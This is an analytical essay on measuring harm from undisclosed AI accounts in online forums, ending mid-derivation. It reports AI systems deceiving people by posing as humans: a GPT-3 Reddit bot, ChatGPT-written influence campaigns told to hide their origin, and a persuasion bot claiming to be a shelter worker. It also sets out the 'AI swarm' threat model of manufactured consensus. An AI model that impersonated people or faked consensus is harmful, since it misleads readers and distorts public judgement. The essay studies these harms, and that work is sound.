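# Measuring the harm of undisclosed AI participants in online discussion

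## Undisclosed machine participants and the harms attributed to them

An undisclosed machine participant is an account or contribution that comes wholly or mainly from an AI system but isn't labeled as such, so readers assume it is a person's. Such participants comment in forums, review products, email public agencies and argue about politics. The worry is that they cause epistemic harm, which is damage to people's ability to form true beliefs, judge sources or know what others think. Researchers disagree about how much of this harm exists, and it is hard to measure.

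In 2020, someone on the Reddit forum AskReddit asked what scared people more than dying. A reply from an account called thegentlemetre said that nothing really did, then added, "I guess I could be scared of the uncertainty of fear itself." It reads like a reply from a thoughtful, slightly pompous person, but the account ran on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. According to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*, the account posted for more than a week before anyone noticed. Some of its posts collected hundreds of upvotes. Its speed, rather than its prose, raised suspicion. Another user wondered how anyone could write such long answers so quickly, and Philip Winston, a software engineer, then traced the account to the model. Models write far better now, and anyone running such an account can avoid this kind of suspicion by posting more slowly.

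### Three cases that studies often mix

Counts of "AI posts" tend to combine three arrangements that differ in who makes the decisions. In an autonomous AI account, software decides when to post and what to write, and a person at most sets it up. In an operator-run persona, a person invents the character, picks the targets and uses AI to write the posts. In AI-assisted writing, a real person uses AI to draft or revise a text and posts it as their own. Only the autonomous account and the operator-run persona are undisclosed machine participants.

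Fully autonomous accounts may be rarer than they seem, even on Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to look for human influence. Agents on the forum wake on a timer, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, and a person prompting it should disrupt the pattern. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human influence, and the rest fell in between. Timing is a crude signal. After a 44-hour outage, every agent needed a person to log it back in, and the irregular accounts returned first, which gives the method some support. But promotional phrases and other signs of human direction in the posts were not associated with the timing. The exact shares therefore deserve less weight than the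 general point that an account labeled "AI agent" can still have a person behind it.

Operators leave better records, partly because some of them use commercial chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT to write replies to real users of the newsletter site Substack and told it to hide any linguistic trace of Russian. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a group, probably in China, that posed as Americans from various backgrounds to complain about data centres' effect on electricity bills. The covert persuasion experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView also belongs here because researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that one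 account in the experiment claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

The distinction between a persona and an autonomous account can be unclear. The research firm Graphika followed more than 500 Telegram accounts with AI-made "ordinary" personas. According to its report *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025), the accounts posted 28 replies within minutes to a video of a Peruvian police officer dressed as the Grinch raiding a drug den. The replies were full of outrage about US policy and global priorities. People had chosen these themes, but it seems unlikely that anyone had watched the video.

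AI-assisted writing can affect a discussion without any fake participants. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) combines a mathematical model of how opinions spread through a network with real network data. It shows that when people have a slightly biased language model rewrite their views, this can shift where the group's opinion settles. A text detector cannot distinguish this case from the other two. If many flagged posts come from real people who had AI help, an estimate of prevalence (the share of posts, pages or accounts that are machine-made) overstates the number of fake participants.

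### Why any harm would be diffuse

Diffuse harm consists of effects that are too small to notice in any one person but may add up across a population. Suppose, for illustration, that machine comments lead one reader in a thousand towards a false belief. In a forum with a million readers, that is a thousand people, none of whom could identify the cause. A survey of 500 readers would probably include none of them.

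Some of the harm may also reach people who never encountered a machine participant, an effect known as spillover. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that moderators of the Reddit forum r/Biohackers had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Companies selling these products had been planting posts there so that chatbots would repeat them to users who might never visit the forum. The ban stopped honest members from starting posts on these subjects, whether or not they had ever read a planted one. It is unclear how much of the spam was AI-written; the moderators also complained of a flood of AI use and a surge of interest in peptides.

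This kind of harm is hard to detect, and it is easy to assert because people never seem to treat the lack of an identifiable victim as evidence against it.

### Reading the numbers

Studies report most of the evidence in a few statistical terms, which an experiment by Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, can illustrate. They put 905 people into three-person teams for a ten-minute text chat. Some teams were all human, and others included one or two AI agents with the same neutral names as everyone else (Kevin, Stuart or Bob). Nobody knew in advance that AI might be present.

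This randomised experiment assigned people to different kinds of team by chance, so the groups were alike on average in every other way. Any later difference between them that is larger than luck would produce therefore comes from the machine rather than from the sort of person who ends up talking to one.

Afterwards, participants guessed which of their teammates were AI. They correctly identified AI teammates 30.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7% to 33.9%. This range allows for chance in who took part; if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value. Participants also mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AI. Because the two rates were so close, a participant's guess that a teammate was AI was almost no evidence that it was.

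The standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of a measure across people, and it lets researchers compare effects measured on different scales. A contrarian agent lowered psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up in the team without penalty, by 0.67 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 25th, which people would notice. A drop of 0.02 SD would move them only to the 49th. The effect of a single comment in a crowded feed is presumably closer to 0.02 SD.

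### Four proposed channels

Machine participants might change people's opinions. An experiment would support this if people who read machine comments ended up with different views from people who read human ones, and still held them weeks later. If a study large enough to detect such a shift found none, that would be evidence against it. Even a clear shift isn't necessarily harmful, because someone who drops a false belief after a machine argues well has gained something, whatever one thinks of the deception. A study of harm therefore has to check whether the new beliefs are less accurate than the old ones, which is difficult because few questions on a debate forum have a known correct answer.

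Undisclosed machines mostly reduce trust in real people only if the machines are discovered or rumoured to be present. Logan MacGregor, a moderator of r/ChangeMyView, told The Washington Post (2025) that the forum had been "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas" and that the experiment there left him feeling violated. Because one moderator cannot speak for the readership, better evidence would be that people who learn of machines in a forum then rate real people's posts as less credible, answer them less or accuse them of being bots. If suspicion fell only on the machines' posts, that would count against this kind of harm, since readers would be judging posts more accurately. The guesses that Yan and colleagues collected suggest that such accuracy is unlikely, at least after a short chat.

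Homogenization is a fall in the variety of wording or views across many people's contributions. Researchers often track it with mean pairwise similarity, the average closeness in meaning between all pairs of texts. If undisclosed machine participants cause homogenization, texts written by people should grow more alike after the machines arrive, and by more than in comparable discussions without them. The prediction fails if similarity stays flat, or rises only because the average includes the machines' own texts.

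In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), players described an abstract shape to randomly chosen partners for 40 rounds. Final descriptions in all-human groups had an average similarity of 0.695. Similarity was 8% higher with 12.5% AI agents, 23% lower with a third, and 0.725 with 75%. In a group that is three-quarters agents, more than half of all pairs consist of two agents, and the agents' wording was similar from the start, so part of the rise at 75% could occur without any human changing their wording. But once agents made up a third of the group or more, the humans moved further towards the agents' wording than the agents moved towards theirs. The shared vocabulary was "rabbit" and "sit" in groups with few agents, and "triangle" and "square" in groups with many.

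The remaining way machine participants could harm readers is by giving them a false picture of what others think. Researchers can test this by asking readers what share of the public holds a view and comparing the answers with a proper survey. If readers exposed to the machines overestimate support for the machines' position more than unexposed readers do, the machines are causing this harm.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is usually less clear. The air quality regulator for greater Los Angeles received more than 20,000 comments opposing a set of clean-heat rules, and its board then rejected the rules 7 to 5, Canary Media reported. Staff had doubts about the emails and contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing, according to Planning Magazine. With only five replies, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from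 roughly 15% to 95%, and people whose names had been misused may have been more likely to reply. The agency never established that AI wrote the comments. Its spokeswoman could not comment on whether the campaign influenced the board, Government Technology reported.

### The argument for synthetic consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues make the fullest case for this last harm in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026). They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, pursue shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Their central fear is synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree, produced by accounts under common control. This appearance can be false even if every post is true.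 The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes it as the illusion that "everyone is saying this".

The argument goes as follows.

1. Influence campaigns staffed by people run into limits of cost and pace. This rests partly on data. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a Twitter campaign in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. That cost and pace explain the failure is an interpretation. People may simply be hard to persuade.
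2. Language models lift those limits. Here the data come from studies in which models cheaply wrote falsehoods that readers rated as more human-like than human ones, and from laboratory settings in which models shifted deep-seated beliefs. A laboratory, where people have agreed to pay attention, is a long way from a feed.
3. Thousands of agents coordinate while appearing unrelated. This is projection. Known operations are cruder: one that OpenAI exposed wrote both the posts and the comments replying to them, as WEKU (2025), a radio station, reported, and users in the Telegram channels that Graphika watched complained openly about bots.
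4. The agents plant the same view in communities that have little contact, so that it seems to command agreement across political divides. This is projection too, and reach is erratic. In February 2026 OpenAI described AI-written posts from a single batch, some of which drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none.
5. Readers follow the apparent majority. Schroeder and colleagues write that citizens "update opinions according to peer norms more than evidence", and give no citation for it. That peers influence people is well established; that they outweigh evidence is a much stronger claim.
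6. Collective judgement gets worse, because the "wisdom of crowds" depends on people judging independently. The premise is sound, and the size of the damage is projection.

The arithmetic behind the sixth step is standard. If 100 people estimate something and their errors are unrelated, the error of their average is typically a tenth of one person's, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If any two people's errors have a correlation ρ, the typical error of the average of n estimates is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) times one person's. When ρ is 0.2 and n is 100, this factor is about 0.46, and adding more people barely reduces it. Nobody has measured how much correlation a swarm would introduce into a real public's estimates.

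Steps 3 and 4 are engineering forecasts, and neither seems to require more than current models can do. Step 5 is more doubtful. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports that in simulations, wording converged on what the feed contained, but spreading a message over many sources gave no reliable advantage at equal exposure. The simulated readers were AI agents, so this is weak evidence about people. Schroeder and colleagues are more cautious than some of their readers. They call their pathways to harm "conditional claims", most likely where platforms reward coordinated messaging, and expect that moves to smaller communities and verified outlets may reduce some of the harms.

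Sceptics reply that the measured effects of covert influence are small. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues conceded in the article's preprint, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), that field experiments "still find modest, if any, attitude shifts". OpenAI likewise considered the data centre campaign significant, but not because of any apparent shift in public opinion.

### Possible benefits

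Machine participants may also do some good, so it is unclear whether their net effect is harmful or beneficial. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, raters scored discussions 0.59 SD higher in teams of two people and one supportive, encouraging agent than in all-human teams. A contrarian agent made discussions worse and people less comfortable, yet people teamed with one other human and that agent improved by 0.85 SD more than people in all-human teams on a task of ranking survival gear. A questionnaire about feelings would have missed this improvement and recorded only the harm.

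Planning Magazine notes that AI tools should also, in theory, help people sharpen the arguments they send to officials. Schroeder and colleagues accept that such tools could bring in citizens who lack time or fluency in the language, provided the tools are clearly disclosed and don't impersonate anyone. This condition matters when weighing benefits against harms, because a benefit that a labelled machine would deliver just as well does not justify a hidden one. Yan and colleagues had no teams with a labelled agent, so their experiment cannot show whether the supportive agent would have helped as much if people had known it was a machine.

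## What the harm is measured against, and how large a study must be

Yan and colleagues might have reached a different answer if they had compared their hidden agents with labelled ones instead of all-human teams. "The effect of hidden AI" is the difference between what happened and a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the thing being studied. People who use the phrase often have different counterfactuals in mind.

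### Three comparisons for one thread

Imagine a thread on a cooking forum in which someone asks whether it is safe to eat rice that sat out overnight. It isn't, because bacteria in cooked rice can produce a toxin that survives reheating. Eight people reply, and so do four undisclosed machine accounts, which all write cheerfully that they do it every week. Suppose that 56% of readers come away believing the rice is safe. (All the percentages for this thread are invented.)

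One counterfactual is the thread without the machines' posts. If 50% of readers would have believed the rice was safe after reading the eight human replies, the machines' posts added 6 percentage points. A moderator deciding whether to remove the accounts needs this figure, provided no one else would post similar replies in their place.

Another comparison is a thread in which people wrote those four replies. If they had posted the same words, readers would have seen the same page and the effect on them would be zero, so the comparison is informative only if the people write what they would really have written. Perhaps two of the four would have mentioned food poisoning, and only 52% of readers would have believed the rice was safe. Using machines instead of people then made a difference of 4 percentage points. When the machines belong to a campaign, the realistic alternative may be hired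 writers working from the same script. The effect per post is then close to zero, and any harm from AI comes from the number of posts the campaign can afford.

If the same four posts had carried an AI label and 53% of readers had still believed the rice was safe, concealment would account for 3 points, and a labelling rule would leave the other 3 in place. So the same thread has three correct effect sizes, 6, 4 and 3 points, depending on the comparison.

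Some evidence suggests that labels change less than one might expect. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that added missing arguments to ten-minute group chats about AI in healthcare. In one experiment with 2,611 people, some versions of the bot were openly identified as AI, and the discussions still covered a wider range of arguments. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) cites a study by Gallegos and colleagues (2025) titled *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. If that holds on forums, AI participants would keep most of their influence on opinion after disclosure, and the case against concealment would have to rest more on trust and consent.

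Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) made several of these comparisons on Reddit in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, using awards instead of arguments. They chose 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users and either left them alone or gave them a badge worth about a dollar. The badge came with a short private message, either from an account that looked like a person's or from one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". Recipients replied more often to the apparent person, but no version of the award made people post more over the next 12 hours than no award did.

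Recipients whom the bot told they had won a lottery posted less than people who got nothing (p = 0.027 for the number of contributions and 0.009 for their total length). A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected values. With eight kinds of award, neither result would remain statistically significant after the correction, so they are weak evidence of harm.

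### Machines present and machines suspected

Rumours of machines can lower trust even when no machines are present, so a study that compares a forum with both machines and rumours to a forum with neither can't separate the two causes. Researchers can separate them with a two-by-two design that varies each independently. They put machines into some threads and not others, and within each kind of thread they warn some participants that machines may be present and tell the rest nothing. The invented scores below show average trust in real people's posts, on a scale from 0 to 10.

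| | No machines in the thread | Machines in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants not warned** | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| **Participants warned** | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The machines lowered trust by 0.1 among people who received no warning, while the warning lowered it by 0.8 in threads without machines. Nearly all of the 0.7 drop between the top left cell and the bottom right one therefore came from the warning, but someone who compared only those two cells would attribute it to the machines.

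The design also shows whether a warning changes the machines' effect on trust. Here the machines lowered trust by 0.1 without a warning and raised it by 0.1 with one, so the two effects differed by 0.2. With four equal groups, the margin of error for this difference, called an interaction, is twice that for the machines' overall effect. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

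Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, ran the half of this design in which participants are warned. They put 221 marketing students into nine threads about Thanksgiving. Three threads had no AI. In the other six, AI agents posted under the same kind of invented display names as the students. Everyone learned from the consent form that AI agents might take part. Afterwards, 61% of respondents from the threads without AI thought someone in their discussion was an AI, compared with 66% and 64% in the two AI conditions.

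Suspicion was about equal in all the groups, so it can't explain much of the difference between them. One large difference was that 63% of the students who posted in threads without AI got no reply, compared with 27% and 21% in threads with it. Every group was warned, so the experiment can't show what the suspicion itself did. Unwarned groups are awkward to run because they involve deceiving people, which has been harder to defend since the r/ChangeMyView experiment.

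People who weren't warned may still suspect that an AI is taking part. They bring their own ideas about bots to a study, and asking them afterwards whether anyone was an AI may plant the thought. It therefore helps to measure what people believed in all four groups instead of inferring it from whether they were warned.

### From one reader to a million

An effect on one reader becomes a total for a population by multiplication:

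additional people with the false belief = people × share exposed × average effect × share of the effect that persists

Suppose a forum has 1,000,000 readers, 20% of them see machine posts on some subject, and the posts raise the share of those who see them holding a false belief by 0.5 percentage points. Immediately afterwards, 1,000 extra people hold the belief. If a third of the effect lasts, about 333 people still hold it later.

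Errors in the inputs multiply, so if each of the last three figures could be half or double its stated value, the total could be anywhere from about 42 to about 2,667. An "average effect" can also hide changes in opposite directions, for instance when some readers accept a false claim and others look it up and learn that it is false.

To measure the 0.5 points directly, researchers would compare two groups, or arms, one that saw the machines' posts and one that didn't. They usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For shares p₁ and p₂ in the two arms, the number of people needed in each arm is about

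7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where the 7.85 comes from the 5% and the 80%. If half the people in one arm hold the belief and 50.5% in the other, the part in square brackets is about 0.5 and the squared difference is 0.000025. Each arm then needs about 157,000 people.

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the arms, so small effects need very large studies. The part of the effect that persists is only a third as large, so a follow-up survey to detect it would need nine times as many people, or about 1.4 million per arm. Studies must also be larger when researchers can't tell who saw the posts. If only 20% of the people in the machine arm were exposed, the average difference between the arms falls to 0.1 points, and each arm needs about 3.9 million people.

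If researchers also ask people about the belief beforehand, and those answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them roughly halves the required sample, to about 80,000 people per arm. That is still far more than a typical laboratory study can recruit.

### When finding nothing is informative

A study with 1,000 people in each arm would have about a 6% chance of detecting a 0.5-point effect. It would find no significant difference about 94% of the time if the effect were real and 95% of the time if there were no effect, so a null result would be very weak evidence against an effect of this size.

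A significant result would be little better. To reach significance, the estimate would have to be at least 4.4 points, nearly nine times the true effect, and about one in four significant results would point in the wrong direction. A striking harm or benefit in a small study of machine comments is therefore a reason to wait for a larger study.

The same study is much better at testing for large effects. It has 80% power to detect a difference of about 6 percentage points, so a null result would be strong evidence against a claim that machine comments change the minds of one reader in ten.

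Researchers who want evidence that an effect is negligible can run an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, and conclude that the true effect is smaller only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Suppose the margin is half a point. If the interval runs from −4.2 to +4.6 points, the study has failed to find an effect, because the interval contains zero, but the interval also contains harms nine times the margin. An interval from −0.3 to +0.4 passes the test. If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 171,000 people per arm for an 80% chance of passing.

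In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave one of the two platforms before the US election. The results for 19,857 Facebook users are one of the best examples of a tight null. The intervals ruled out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction on issue polarization and on the perceived legitimacy of the election. For a belief that half of people hold, 0.04 SD is 2 percentage points. Even with this many participants and Meta's help, the study could only rule out effects at least about four times as large as the one in the forum example.

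Their estimate for affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one, was less precise. Allcott and colleagues found a fall of 0.031 SD, with an interval from almost zero to a fall of 0.062, which was not significant after they corrected for the number of outcomes. They cite an estimate that this kind of polarization has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the interval includes effects as large as nearly three years of growth.

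Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, are another way to weigh a null result. In a study of people who left Facebook in France, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports Bayes factors of 0.06 to 0.14 for effects on polarization. The data were about 7 to 17 times more likely if leaving had no effect than if the alternative hypothesis were true. This is positive evidence for no effect, but its strength depends on how large an effect the alternative assumes.

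### Spillover and whole communities

The calculations so far leave out spillover. If readers of the rice thread pass the advice on to their flatmates, the total effect can be much larger than the effect on those exposed. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, describe a nationwide Facebook experiment in which users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. This produced about 60,000 additional votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. If a false belief spread at the same rate, the 333 people above would become almost 1,900. But nothing suggests that it would, and people may also correct each other.

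Spillover also distorts the comparison between the arms. Suppose researchers hide machine comments from a random half of a forum's members. Those members still read replies from people who saw the comments, and may pick up the same ideas from them. If the comments raise a belief by 4 points among members who see them and by 1 point among the rest, the measured difference is only 3 points. Spillover violates the assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption.

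Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that this mostly pushes estimates towards zero, and that it may partly explain the many near-zero results from social media experiments. This seems right as a general tendency, but a null result still isn't evidence of harm, and the bias can go the other way. For example, if bots leave a treated forum for a control forum, the control forum gets worse and the treatment looks more effective than it was.

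The usual remedy is cluster randomisation. Researchers randomly assign whole communities to have AI participants or not, so that people who talk to each other are mostly in the same arm. Where there are no clear communities, researchers can divide the network into closely connected groups. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) proposes a method of this kind for platforms' own experiments.

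The cost is statistical. Members of one community resemble each other, so the five-hundredth member adds less information than a stranger would. With m people per community, the required sample grows by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the answers of two members of the same community. With 500 members per community, even a ρ of 0.02 gives a design effect of about 11. The study then needs about 1.7 million people per arm instead of 157,000, or some 3,400 communities per arm. Larger communities would hardly reduce that number. Even with unlimited members in each, the study would need more than 3,100 communities per arm, because its precision is limited mainly by the number of independent communities.

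An experiment that assigns whole forums to its arms can therefore include many people and still have little statistical power. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a 63-day trial of a moderation tool on Reddit with 97,616 users, who came from only 33 forums. If researchers assigned 33 forums of that size to two arms, with the same ρ, the smallest difference they could detect would be about 7 points.

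The Thanksgiving experiment had three threads in each condition. Chakraborty and colleagues report that students' own posts were less alike in the threads with AI, but similarity is a property of a whole thread, so each comparison between two conditions compares only three values with three. There are only 20 ways to divide six threads into two groups of three, so even if every thread in one condition had lower similarity than every thread in the other, a two-sided permutation test would give a p-value of 0.1.

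A trial of feasible size could detect large harms, however. Detecting a 5-point rise in a false belief, with the same community size and correlation, takes about 34 communities in each arm. A trial with around 70 forums could therefore test the more alarming predictions about machine participants, but it could not usefully measure an effect of half a point.

### Designs that researchers could use

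*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) rates six established types of social media experiment on nine properties, including realism, control and isolation between groups. Surveys, mock platforms and simulations rated well on control and isolation but poorly on realism, while experiments on live platforms were realistic but poorly isolated. No established type combined high realism with at least a medium rating for control, reproducibility, independence from the platform, and compliance with ethical and legal rules. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but the same trade-off applies to the options for studying undisclosed AI participants.

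| Design | What it compares | What researchers assign |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting forum with hidden AI | Machines present or absent, hidden or labelled | Threads or small groups |
| Removal of detected accounts | Machines left in place or taken out | Communities |
| Staggered verification or disclosure rules | Change in places with and without the rule | Usually nothing, since the platform or government decides |
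| Browser-side filtering | Machine posts visible, hidden or labelled | Individual readers |
| Paying people to leave | The whole platform or none of it | Individual users |

A forum whose members have consented to a study gives researchers the most control, and it is the only design here in which they know for certain which participants are machines. It can cover all three counterfactuals and, if an ethics board allows researchers to leave some participants unwarned, the full two-by-two design. But people who have signed up for a study about online discussion may read more attentively and suspiciously than they would at home. The Thanksgiving threads lasted four days, with visits of about six minutes, and participants had little at stake. Researchers can learn from such forums how machines change a conversation, but the results are a poor basis for estimating how much harm machines do on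 Reddit.

In a randomised removal trial, a real platform would run a detector across all its communities, then delete the flagged accounts in a random half and leave them in the rest. No published trial seems to have done this for undisclosed AI accounts. The moderation trial on Reddit is a partial precedent because it shows that a platform can test a change on real communities. Its designers disregarded effects between communities because 97% of users' later posts were in the forum where they had joined the trial. That is encouraging for a design that assigns whole forums, but it is not evidence against spillover within them.

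Detection errors would distort the measured effect of removing machine accounts. If the detector caught 60% of them and the effect were proportional to their number, the study would measure 60% of the effect and need almost three times the sample to detect it. If the detector mistook real people for machines, they would lose their accounts, and the harm from silencing them would reduce the measured benefit of removal.

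A more basic difficulty is that removing machines doesn't necessarily undo what they did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such a test to measuring what a language app has taught people by having long-time users stop for a week. The users would remain fluent, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. The researchers also describe an experiment on X in which switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one had an effect, but switching the other way had none. A study that removes machines could therefore measure what a clean-up achieves but miss harm that accumulated over years.

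### Staggered rules and difference-in-differences

Sometimes a platform or a government creates the comparison by introducing a rule in some places before others. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Suppose a forum starts verifying that its members are human, and trust among them rises from 5.0 to 5.4. In a similar forum without the rule, trust rises from 5.2 to 5.3. The estimated effect is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The forums don't have to start at the same level of trust, and anything that moves both equally, such as a news story about bots, cancels out.

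The method depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the rule, trust in the first forum would have changed by as much as it did in the second. Nobody can check this directly, because the first forum did adopt the rule. Researchers instead check whether trust followed similar trends in the two forums beforehand, which is useful but not conclusive.

The assumption is doubtful whenever forums adopt a rule because of how things are going. If moderators introduce verification while bots are multiplying and trust is falling, trust may keep falling for a while and make the rule look useless. If they introduce it after one unusually bad month, trust would probably have recovered anyway, but the rule will seem to have caused the recovery. Forums that adopted the rule earlier are also poor comparisons if its effect on them is still growing, so it is safer to compare each new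 adopter with forums that haven't adopted it yet.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers used Facebook's staggered introduction at American colleges to estimate its effect on mental health. The roll-out of an AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org offered a similar opportunity.

Reddit may provide the next natural experiment. It plans to make people log in before they can browse, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave unauthorised scraping and automated traffic as a key reason, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). If Reddit introduces the change country by country, researchers could compare the countries. A simple before-and-after comparison would be unconvincing, because Reddit's weekly US users and its traffic from search engines were already down in the third quarter, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in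 experience* (2026). A login is also a poor substitute for verification, because software can log in and many human readers who never had an account will leave.

Reddit asks accounts to prove that a person is behind them only if it already suspects them, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a commentary that relies on earlier press coverage. Comparing these accounts with the rest would mix the effect of the check with the effect of whatever made them suspicious. If Reddit scored accounts for suspicion and shared the scores, researchers could compare accounts just above the cut-off for a check with those just below it. These two groups should be much more alike.

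### Filtering in the browser and paying people to leave

A browser extension can change what one person sees without the platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a 10-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model found posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. According to Northeastern University, people who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler.

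An extension for studying undisclosed AI participants could hide suspected AI posts for some people, label them for others and leave them unchanged for the rest, so one experiment would cover two of the three counterfactuals. Much of the software already exists. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes a tool that alters posts either in a "blind" mode, where participants don't know about the changes, or in an "aware" mode, where they can switch back to the originals.

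The filter, like removal, would depend on a detector. It would hide a machine's comment but not people's replies to it, so participants would still get much of its content and might well guess what was missing. Piccardi and colleagues could mostly avoid this problem because they were interested in the posts themselves. Studies that use an extension are also limited to people who agree to install one. The practical guide *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) notes that its extension had only been tested on desktop computers, and that the platform's algorithm may react to the participants' changed behaviour.

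Scale is the larger obstacle. A study that splits 1,256 people evenly into two arms has 80% power to detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in a belief that half of them hold, before any adjustment for earlier answers. Platforms can run much larger studies. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to reduce how much people saw from like-minded sources and found no fall in polarization. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that even in that study, the posts available to participants came from friends whose own feeds had not changed. Such partnerships are also rare, as the commentary *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* points out, and later changes to a platform may make the findings obsolete.

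Open platforms could ease this dependence. On Bluesky, outside developers can build feeds, apps and moderation services that people use in everyday browsing, and Condom-Tibau and colleagues suggest running experiments through them. A moderation service could label suspected AI accounts for a random half of its subscribers, on phones as well as desktops. The experiment would still reach only people who had chosen to subscribe, and they would continue to talk to people who hadn't.

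Experiments that pay people to leave a platform have the strongest record of precise results but the weakest connection to undisclosed AI participants. Allcott and colleagues offered one group $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and a control group $25 to stay off for one. Once the control group's week ended, daily use was about 83% lower in the six-week group than in the control group. The method can also detect small effects. Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD.

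Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to get its sample of 19,857, fewer than one in 500, and people willing to give up Facebook for $150 may differ from those who aren't. Individual departures also leave the rest of the network unchanged. Most importantly for measuring the harm of undisclosed AI participants, people who leave give up everything at once, including friends, news, advertisements and AI participants. Those who left Facebook knew less about recent news, by 0.098 SD, and may have been slightly better at recognising false stories. They also spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps, which presumably have AI participants too.

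Researchers might come closer by paying people to move for six weeks to a forum that verifies its members, instead of paying them to leave. A control group would move to a similar forum that doesn't verify its members. The two forums would have to be alike in everything else, including how many people there were to talk to.

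## Estimating how many participants are machines

Knowing which posts come from machines is necessary for removing machine accounts, hiding their posts in the browser and working out how many readers they reach. Almost every published figure comes from text detectors, which examine only the wording.

### How a text detector works

There are two main kinds of AI-text detector. One is a supervised classifier, which is trained on texts of known origin and learns which patterns of wording go with human and AI authors. The other uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. Language models write by choosing likely words, so their text tends to be more predictable than human text. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, compares the probability of a text with that of slightly altered versions. AI text is usually more probable than its altered versions, while human text is often about equally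 probable.

Either kind of detector produces a score, and researchers classify a text as AI-written if its score exceeds a threshold they choose. The score is easy to misread. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of an instructor trying to interpret an essay's score of "98% AI-generated". It could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that resembles AI writing.

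Sensitivity is the share of machine-made texts that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-written texts that it doesn't flag. Both depend on the detector's threshold and on who wrote the text. Schnell describes an early test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After the testers used AI to revise the essays, the average fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors.

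### Why the share of flagged posts misleads

If a share p of posts is machine-made, the flagged posts are a mixture of machine posts that the detector catches and human posts that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

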